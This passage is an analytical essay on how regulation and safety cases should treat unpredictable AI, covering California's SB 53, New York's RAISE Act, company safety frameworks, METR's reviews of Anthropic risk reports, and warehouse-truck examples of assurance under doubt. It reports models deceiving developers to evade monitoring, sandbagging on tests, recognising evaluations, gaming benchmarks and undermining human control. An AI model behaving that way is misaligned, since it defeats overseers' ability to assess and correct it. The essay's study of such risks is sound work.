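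### Compute and revenue in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU threshold. The largest Llama 3.1 model falls between the two thresholds. Developers of covered models must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

Heavier duties apply to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk roughly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. But it lets each company decide which capabilities could pose such a risk and how to test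 for them.

SB 53 requires companies to report some unforeseen behaviour after it happens. A company has to report when a model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Repeated reports wouldn't put the company's next model in a stricter class.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its original version applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and more than $100 million of computing. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, lawmakers then replaced much of the text with California's, including its definition of the models covered. The law firm Davis Polk lists developers' main duties as filing disclosures, publishing detailed risk-management documents and reporting safety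 incidents within 72 hours.

New York's revenue threshold is the same as California's. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation, which is also California's cap per violation, and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The duties may become more specific, because New York's financial regulator has broad power to write rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They may also face a legal challenge, because a presidential order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to the firm's earlier note, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

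Revenue indicates reasonably well which developers can afford the paperwork, but it is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no product could train a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations and still avoid the heavier duties in both states.

### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

In their frameworks, the companies mostly promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. The table compares three of these frameworks.

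| Framework | What calls for stricter safeguards | How it handles uncertain tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | Only measurable risks get thresholds |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and undermining human control | Early-warning tests raise an alert before a model reaches the level |
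| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, third version, 2026 | Capability thresholds, together with periodic reports on overall risk | The reports state the main sources of doubt, and outside reviewers comment |

OpenAI requires safeguards before release at the High level, where a model could make existing routes to severe harm worse. At the Critical level, where a model could open up new routes, it also requires them during development. OpenAI sets such thresholds only for risks that can be measured. It puts several less settled risks on a separate research list, including long-range autonomy and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Nobody can apply a threshold without a test, but this approach leaves some of the behaviour that is hardest to assess without a threshold.

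Google DeepMind comes closer to using doubt as a trigger. A model reaches one of the company's capability levels when it is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its situation, that without further safeguards the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

Companies have also acted on doubt. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against its use for weapons because the company could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, though it hadn't established that it had. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biology with ChatGPT agent two months later. In both cases the doubt concerned one named capability. None of the three frameworks requires stricter safeguards simply because a model is erratic or because earlier forecasts about it were wrong.

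Anthropic may have moved away from such a rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the third version of the company's policy drops unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is valuable when tests go out of date within months, but it also lets a company continue when it can't learn enough from the tests.

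Calvin also objects that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use. This matters because SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under that law, while the state would find it harder to enforce promises the company makes elsewhere.

### The argument from inability

A company that releases a powerful model, or uses it internally, increasingly has to make a safety case for it. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four types:

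- **Inability:** the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** safeguards would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause one but wouldn't.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that have earned trust judge it to be safe.

For version D, an inability argument would be that the agent plans too poorly to get around the scanner. A control argument would be that the scanner overrules the agent, and a trustworthiness argument would be that the agent reliably chooses safe routes.

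Showing that a model can't carry out a certain attack is especially useful when its behaviour is hard to predict, because an assessor can rule out the attack without knowing how the model will respond to any given request. A model can therefore be unpredictable and still fairly safe.

To argue that a model can't cause a particular harm, the developer describes how the harm would happen, then looks for easier tasks that any model able to cause it could also do. Testers give the model good tools and many attempts. If it still fails, they infer that it can't cause the harm. Success doesn't show that the model is dangerous, since causing the harm may be much harder than the tasks, but the developer can no longer make this argument.

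Suppose the harm would require a project that takes a skilled person 256 hours, and the length of project that models can complete doubles every four months. A model that barely passes a 16-hour test is four doublings, or 16 months, from being able to complete that project. If the next model passes easily and the testers have no test longer than that, they know only that its limit is above 16 hours, which could mean 20 hours or 300. They could build a 128-hour test, but that takes a lot of expert work, and models may already pass it easily by the time it is ready.

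An inability argument also holds only if a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested. Users may later find better tools or prompts that let the model succeed, and a model that recognises the test may deliberately underperform. The argument therefore depends slightly on predicting the model's behaviour, and will depend on it more as models get better at recognising tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how much more a developer has to argue when it can't rely solely on a model being unable to cause harm. Its case on misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend, consists of eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, undetected misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely.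 As evidence against such undetected misalignment, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, its actual training methods and its alignment tests. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment, but considers this only "somewhat likely" for undetected, pervasive misalignment.

Anthropic lists four limitations: the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, they might recognise tests more often, and they might misbehave in particular situations that testers haven't found. All four are kinds of unpredictability. They lower the company's confidence in its conclusion, but they don't trigger a fixed additional requirement.

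Anthropic also raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as a security blogger reports in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It kept the risk from automated research and development at "low", but with less confidence, because the models now do so well on its best task-based tests that the scores no longer show the models' limits.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's case

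METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several versions of Anthropic's argument. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the case for Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how likely the alignment tests were to detect a problem, given that the model often recognised tests. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

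Capability testers were also running out of hard tasks. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to find the model's upper limit quickly, but couldn't find one. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

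Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August case on misalignment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

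A reassuring result is weak evidence if the methods would probably have produced it even if the risk were high. Suppose they produce a "low risk" result 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. An assessor who was 90% confident beforehand that the risk was low should be only about 92% confident afterwards. These numbers are invented, but they show how METR could agree with Anthropic's conclusion and still find the argument for it weak.

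Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, which makes their criticism more credible. But with so little access, they could do little to confirm that the risk was low.

METR had much more access for its next assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Readers can check less of the reasoning this time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),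 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. In September, before finishing that assessment and with much less inside information, METR (2026) had judged the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain.

The inability argument still holds for full automation of AI research, but it now rests more on expert judgement than on tests that the models clearly fail. The arguments that would have to replace it are weaker. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to do well on the benchmarks.

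In its June progress report, METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of single models at public release. Developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so an assessment at release can come months after the risk began.

### Compute, capability, autonomy and use

Each of these stands in for a risk that nobody can measure directly, and they relate to unpredictability in quite different ways.

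| Stand-in | Main advantage | Main weakness | Relation to unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Known before training and fairly easy to check | Ignores what the model can do and where people use it | Weak, and sometimes the reverse of what one might expect |
| Capability | Closest to the harm itself | Tests saturate or miss abilities | Limits how bad a surprise could be, but not how likely it is |
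| Autonomy | A customer can often reduce it | Misses harm done through advice to people | Affects whether anyone can correct a surprise in time |
| Use | Shows who could be hurt, and how | Depends on the purpose the supplier states | A narrow use makes tests more representative |

Compute works best for deciding which models deserve a closer look, as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024, and is a poor basis for deciding how strict the safeguards should be. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took $10^{25}$ operations to train in 2024 would take about $1.25\times10^{24}$ two years later. It would have the same abilities but would not be presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission can adjust the threshold, but would have to do so often.

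More compute doesn't reliably make a model more erratic. On the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, the strongest models were far more consistent than a small, cheap one. A rule based on compute may therefore require more oversight of a model whose everyday answers are easier to predict. This is justified because a more capable model could do more harm on the rare occasions when it goes wrong.

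A system can also be highly capable but have little autonomy, or the reverse. A model that only answers questions may know enough to help someone make a weapon, while a much weaker agent that controls twenty trucks can injure people. Version D's owner can reduce the danger from the trucks by requiring a person to approve each route. The agent would be no easier to predict, but the person could reject a bad plan before a truck moved.

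Use is the most informative of the four when it is narrow and stable, because testers can then collect realistic cases. It is less reliable when suppliers define it themselves. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, whether a system has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider sets. A system intended only for automation, convenience or "performance optimisation" doesn't have one. A supplier could sell version D purely as a tool for faster deliveries and leave emergency stops to the scanner. The agent would then have no safety function under the amendment, even though it would still decide how fast the trucks drive and how close they come to the pickers.

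## Should unpredictability itself raise the burden?

A supplier that markets version D only as a way to speed up deliveries could avoid the stricter duties, even though nobody can predict which routes the agent will choose. People who want the rules to account for this unpredictability may be asking for any of three things, and an argument for one often gives little support to the others.

Suppose the warehouse owner wants a brake that fails in at most one encounter in 10,000. The owner could set a stricter target for version B, the less predictable system, such as one in 100,000. Or the owner could keep the same target and ask for more evidence, so that version A's maker might need a code review and a few hundred tests, and version B's maker tens of thousands of trials. The owner could also give version B less authority until the evidence exists, letting it begin by sounding a horn or by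 driving at walking pace in a single aisle.

All three have supporters. Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded by people whose relatives died or were badly hurt in traffic, wants a stricter target. According to Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer*, it proposed in June 2026 that automated vehicles be at least ten times safer than human drivers before full commercial deployment. The rule would cover all automated vehicles, including any that are easy to predict. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September that AI "cannot lower safety expectations", and that the focus is on the additional evidence, controls and oversight it needs. FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* favours limited authority, starting with functions whose failure would have minor consequences and moving to more critical ones as experience grows.

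### How doubt adds to the risk

An assessor who knows little about a system beforehand needs more failure-free trials to reach the same confidence. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show what happens if the system goes into service while the doubt remains. They start from the fact that careful safety claims sometimes turn out to be badly wrong, as with the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant. Let $q_L$ be the claimed probability of failure, $p_L$ the assessor's confidence in the claim, and $q_H$ the worst the probability could be if the claim is wrong. The probability of failure the next time the system has to act is then at most

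$$p_L\,q_L+(1-p_L)\,q_H$$

If an assessor is 99% sure that a system's chance of failure is one in a billion, and the worst case is one in 1,000, the upper bound on that chance is about one in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the assessor's 1% doubt.

The same formula separates the three demands quite well. Suppose each brake is claimed to fail once in 10,000 encounters, but could fail as often as once in 100 if the claim is wrong. The confidence levels below are invented.

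| Case | Upper bound on the chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Version A, 99.9% confidence | 1 in 9,100 |
| Version B, 90% confidence | 1 in 920 |
| Version B with a ten times stricter claim, still 90% confidence | 1 in 990 |
| Version B with more evidence, 99% confidence | 1 in 5,000 |
| Version B, 90% confidence, with a backup that limits the worst case to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,300 |

A stricter target hardly changes the bound, because the danger is that the assessment is wrong, and a more ambitious claim doesn't make that less likely. A stricter target does help against ordinary measurement error, which is why Pai required a miss rate of 0.1 when 0.124 would have been enough. But if the worry is that the network never detects a whole group of pickers, it is better to ask for more evidence or a backup.

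The last row follows a workshop suggestion by Strigini (2025). Safety analyses often contain facts that would support a weaker claim even if the main one failed, but engineers usually don't use them. For version B, facts about the scanner could support the weaker claim.

### What an average leaves out

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the problem with six imaginary self-driving cars that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. Car A does badly only on winding roads, and car B only in fog. The performance of cars C and D depends on both factors in a fairly simple way, while the failures of E and F follow no pattern that a simple forecaster can find. The owner of car A can avoid winding roads and have a good car. The owner of car F has no similar way to avoid its failures, but a buyer who saw only the average would think the two cars equally good.

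An average accident rate also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Suppose 10,000 trucks each have a one in 10,000 chance per year of an accident from a worn part. The fleet has one accident a year on average, and more than five in a year would be very unusual, so an insurer can set a premium. Suppose instead that the trucks all use the same neural network, and each year there is a one in 10,000 chance that a new style of work jacket makes it fail on every truck. The average is still one accident a year, but the fleet would almost certainly have a perfect record until the year in which every truck fails, and no premium based on that record would cover it. In practice someone would stop the trucks after the first few accidents, so the example is a reason to start with a small fleet and keep the power to withdraw it, but it doesn't show that the average should be lower.

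It also matters who the failures harm. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, argue that a vehicle can reduce total harm and still be unacceptable if it shifts risk onto vulnerable people or drives in ways that would count as negligence in a person. A brake that cut accidents by a fifth but failed mainly for workers who restock the bottom shelf would shift risk in this way. The remedy is separate evidence about those workers, which even the strictest overall target doesn't require.

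A heavier burden might also encourage simpler designs. FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) includes a guiding principle of reducing the number of modes and settings a pilot has to manage, so that the system's behaviour is "predictable and unambiguous" to the pilot. If makers can save a year of testing by letting the scanner control the brake, many will. The incentive works only if the burden falls when the design becomes simpler. A fixed extra burden on every learned system would push makers towards hand-written programs of any size, including the one with four hundred rules. It could also favour designs that are simple but unpleasant to use. Workers who lose an hour a day to needless stops may well find a way to switch the scanner off.

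### Neutrality between technologies

Braband and Schäbe's argument against separate integrity levels for AI can also be made on moral grounds. A picker hit by a truck is hurt just as badly whether a relay, a program or a neural network failed, so the law should protect the picker equally against all three and leave the choice of technology to the maker.

This is a good argument against a stricter target but not against requiring more evidence, because equal protection depends on what people have reason to believe about the brake as well as on what its maker claims. In the table, the maker claims the same for versions A and B, but as far as anyone can tell the picker is about ten times as likely to be hit by version B. Requiring the same evidence for both would leave that difference in place.

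Lawmakers already use the word "neutral" in a sense that allows stricter rules for systems that are hard to predict. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on machinery products* (2021) calls machinery law technology neutral because it sets safety requirements without prescribing how to meet them. The same proposal would add machines with AI safety functions to the high-risk list and stop makers of high-risk machines from checking their own work, partly because the Commission doubted whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale.

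A rule can also respond to uncertainty without mentioning learning. The British Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), which a later issue has replaced, required a safety argument in proportion to the potential risk, "the complexity of the system and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances involved". Both a neural network in a new warehouse and an unusual hand-written controller would have needed a longer argument than a laser scanner.

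### Is "learned" the right trigger?

A regression with three weights, like the truck's stopping-distance formula, is learned but easy to predict, while a hand-written program with a million lines is hard to predict. A rule that raised the burden for all learned systems would therefore require too much assurance for the regression and too little for the program.

The objection is right that the label "learned" should not itself trigger extra evidence. The trigger should be an assessor's inability to say what a component will do in untested scenarios, whatever the cause. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, avoids relying on the label by naming "black box software or artificial intelligence components" together as causes of unknown performance in such scenarios.

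Anyone can check in a minute whether a system is "learned", whereas two competent assessors could argue for months about how uncertain they are about its behaviour. A sensible compromise would be to ask the maker of any learned system how predictable its behaviour is, rather than assume that it is unpredictable. The maker of the three-weight regression could answer in an afternoon and return to the ordinary rules. Makers of very large conventional programs should have to answer the same question.

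### The cost of waiting

If a learned system is already safer than what it replaces, each month spent gathering evidence before its release leads to avoidable deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this case for self-driving cars by modelling 500 possible futures for American roads. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of them. In one, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and are about 90% safer by 2035. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. By 2070 the early start has saved about 1.1 million lives and the late start 580,000. According to RAND, waiting for large safety gains did not reduce long-run deaths under any of the conditions they explored.

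This is a strong argument against a stricter target. The "ten times safer" rule from Families for Safe Streets means 90% fewer accidents, which is about the reduction required in the late scenario, although the group would apply the rule only to full-scale deployment.

The objection is weaker against asking for more evidence, since Kalra and Groves assume that everyone knows how safe the cars are. In Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*, Kalra concedes that "no one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety". Suppose a car is 10% safer than a human driver with a probability of 80%, but 50% more dangerous if that assessment is wrong. The expected harm, as a fraction of the human level, is

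$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times1.5=1.02$$

so introducing the car would probably do slightly more harm than good. If the car is 95% safer in the good case, which is what Waymo says about its cars and serious crashes, the same amount of doubt leaves the expected harm at 0.34. A large advantage can therefore outweigh a good deal of doubt, while a small one can't. Regulators who delay a system with a large and well-supported advantage should have to justify the deaths that the delay causes.

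Kalra also thought the best time to start was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, because one bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry. (RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a self-driving company, and states that neither the spouse nor the company influenced the report.)

Limiting a system's authority avoids much of the choice between waiting and releasing it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, describe how a small fleet can gather the evidence that justifies a larger one. They calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation for which the risk of a mishap stays acceptable, and each stretch of safe operation extends it. If the record supports another 60,000 encounters, ten trucks that each meet 20 people a day would reach that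 limit in 300 days, and a hundred trucks would reach it in 30. An owner who expands too fast therefore operates beyond what the evidence supports. Bishop and colleagues expect confidence to build most easily for small numbers of vehicles doing limited tasks in protected places, so the method suits a warehouse better than a public road.

People face the most risk in the early period. In an example from their later paper, Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is 80% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and assumes nothing about the other 20%. The system has to complete 1,000 demands without an accident before the assessor can believe that it fails at most once in 10,000. Version B could complete those 1,000 encounters in five days on ten trucks. The scanner would still control the brake and the network's decisions would only be recorded, so no picker would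 depend on the network during that time.

### People get licences without a safety case

Nobody can read a human driver's brain either, or test a driver on every road. Governments still license people after a short test, and licensed drivers cause tens of thousands of deaths a year in the United States alone. It can seem unfair to demand a thousand pages of safety argument for a machine that may well drive better.

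One reply is to test machines the way we test people. The Associated Press (2024) reported that Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, called for a national driver's test that such vehicles would have to pass before using public roads. Liu describes this as a minimum standard for basic competence. That seems the right role for it, since a short test works for people only because examiners already know so much about them. An examiner can assume that a teenager who stops for a pedestrian in the test will also stop for one who is kneeling, carrying a mannequin or wearing a raincoat, because the teenager has seen people in every posture for 17 years. The examiner can't assume this about version B. Even the best language models fail some questions that people find easy, often while answering three close variants correctly, so a test designed for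 people would check for failures in the wrong places.

The FAA gives a similar reason for its principle that nobody should treat AI as a person. Even when a system does a job that a person used to do, its malfunctions are "notably different", so a pilot who expects human mistakes will watch for the wrong ones. The system also can't take responsibility for an accident, so the people who designed it must.

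Two other points in the comparison with human drivers favour the heavier burden. A network's blind spot affects every car in the fleet at once, whereas a driver's bad habit affects only one car. Many governments also bar new drivers from driving at night or with a car full of friends until they have some months of experience. The comparison therefore supports restricting a system's authority at first, even if it counts against requiring extensive paperwork before the first trip.

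### Gaming a predictability score

If the burden depends on a measured score, developers will work on the score. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes this danger plain with its own definition. The paper measures unpredictability as the lowest average penalty that any forecaster from a chosen class can achieve when predicting whether the system will succeed. If a system succeeds 70% of the time and nothing indicates when, the best forecast is 70% every time. With a squared-error penalty that gives

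$$0.7\times(1-0.7)^2+0.3\times(0-0.7)^2=0.21$$

A system that fails every time gets a perfect score of 0, so the paper pairs the score with average performance to identify systems that do well on both.

In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) report eight dimensions separately, so that a strong result on one can't hide a weak result on another. They also let a few results override the rest. If a system takes unsafe actions in at least 20% of cases, its safety rating drops to zero whatever else it does. If a benchmark shows too many signs that its questions were in the training data, its result doesn't count. These rules are useful protections against careless reporting, but the thresholds seem very lenient for physical machines, since an agent that sent trucks into occupied aisles on 19% of its trips would not trigger the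 safety override.

A better protection is to have an outside assessor do the scoring. The assessor could write down forecasts for situations the developer hasn't seen and check them against what the system does. The developer could then make the system easier to forecast only by making it behave more regularly in situations the assessor chooses, which is mostly what a regulator would want.

The definition also makes unpredictability depend on the forecaster's resources, so a better-funded assessor would find the same network more predictable. A small company that can't afford good forecasts would face a heavier burden for the same product. This awkward result is hard to avoid if the burden is supposed to depend on what people know about a system, but it is a reason for regulators to pay for shared tools.

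### Surprising moves and an expected win

This leaves open what the assessor should try to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *Vingean uncertainty* discusses a case in which the result is easy to predict even though the actions are not. The article is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once proposed a story about a superhumanly intelligent character and received a rejection letter saying that nobody could write it.

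Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers couldn't predict every move it would make. If they could have, they could have played as well as it did by making those moves themselves. But they knew it would try to win and was very good at it. Yudkowsky compares it with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each turn, an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with exactly those probabilities. The observer is equally uncertain about the next move of both programs, yet expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A strange move from Deep Blue probably means that it has found something the observer missed, while a strange move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

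So a system's results can be predictable even when its actions aren't. It would be a mistake to demand more evidence for version D merely because nobody can list its routes in advance, since a good route planner ought to find routes that the owner didn't think of.

People could expect Deep Blue to win because they knew it was trying to, and winning was exactly what its programmers wanted. Version D's owner can be fairly sure that the pallets will arrive on time, because the agent works towards that, but can't be as sure that nobody will get hurt along the way. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* says that people could predict that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would achieve its goals, but not which actions it would take, and harm to bystanders comes from those actions. A more capable agent is more certain to deliver the pallets on time, but its side effects are no easier to foresee.

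The setting also matters. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. We can't say the same of an agent that can run code and send messages to workers.

Predicting the outcome is enough if the prediction covers the harm people want to avoid and holds in all the conditions of use, and if the system can't do damage outside the area the assessor considered. A supervisor such as the scanner's speed limit can provide much of this even if no one knows the agent's aims.

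People who work alongside a machine need to be able to predict what it will do next, even when its outcomes are reliable. A picker who steps aside for a truck needs to know which way it will turn in the next two seconds. Under the FAA's automation framework, pilots must likewise be able to predict what the system will do early enough to intervene.

### Four rules applied to the four brakes

The arguments above lead to different rules. The last rule in this table is only an illustration, because nobody appears to have proposed it. What each rule would mean for the brakes is a matter of judgement.

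| Rule | Proposed by | Version A | Version B | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition above a severity level | EASA, as an initial limit | Allowed | May warn a driver but not control the brake | Excluded | May not control the brake |
| Grid of technology class and usage | ISO/IEC, in TR 5469 | Outside the grid | Allowed if developers can justify a set of methods | No adequate methods yet | No adequate methods yet |
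| One target, with evidence scaled to uncertainty | Ministry of Defence in 2007; EASA in part | Review and ordinary tests | Large independent tests, including rare postures, or a backup | Fresh evidence for each update | More than anyone could gather, unless a supervisor controls the trucks |
| Authority that grows with correct advance predictions | Nobody (illustration) | Full authority after a short trial | Recording only, then slow speeds, then normal ones | Authority drops back after each update | Proposes routes first, then gains one task at a time |

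A prohibition is easy to enforce and doesn't depend on anyone's tests being good, which is valuable while the tests are poor. But it applies no matter how good a maker's evidence is. Version B would still be barred from operating the brake even if a million trials showed it was better than the scanner. The regulator has to remember to raise the limit, and the harm from delay grows until it does.

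The grid rightly leaves the three-weight regression under the ordinary standards. The grid's weakness is that it puts versions C and D in the same box, although version D's possible behaviour is far more varied.

The case for a heavier burden best supports scaling the evidence to the uncertainty, because this keeps one target for every picker and lets a simpler design meet it with less evidence. EASA supports something close to this, but scales the effort to the risk and to how far people rely on the system, rather than to uncertainty. A tool whose output someone else fully checks may need no separate approval. The difficulty with scaling to uncertainty is that somebody has to decide how uncertain the assessor is. In the earlier table, moving from 90% to 99% confidence cut version B's bound to about a fifth, so a maker has a strong incentive to argue for 99%.

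The illustrative rule is meant to replace that argument with a record of forecasts and results. Before each month, an outside assessor would seal forecasts, such as how many needless stops the trucks will make in each aisle and which staged encounters the network will get wrong. Authority would grow only if the forecasts were right and the forecast behaviour was safe. If the assessor correctly predicted that version B would miss people behind racks, the owner would still have to keep the network from controlling the brake near the racks. The closest published idea is Strigini's remark that "surprise-free operation under strict monitoring" should increase confidence, which goes a little further than counting accidents.

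Counting surprises is useful because they are more frequent than accidents. Suppose one encounter in 100 surprises the assessor, and one surprise in 100 ends in an accident. In a month with 6,000 encounters, the assessor would see about 60 surprises but have a 55% chance of seeing no accident. An owner who looked only at accidents would probably see none and expand the fleet.

A record of good forecasts can't rule out behaviour that occurs once in ten million requests. It also loses much of its value when the work changes, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculated for a car moving from winter to summer driving. An agent approved on such a record to plan daytime routes in one warehouse would have to build most of that record again before planning routes for the night shift in another.
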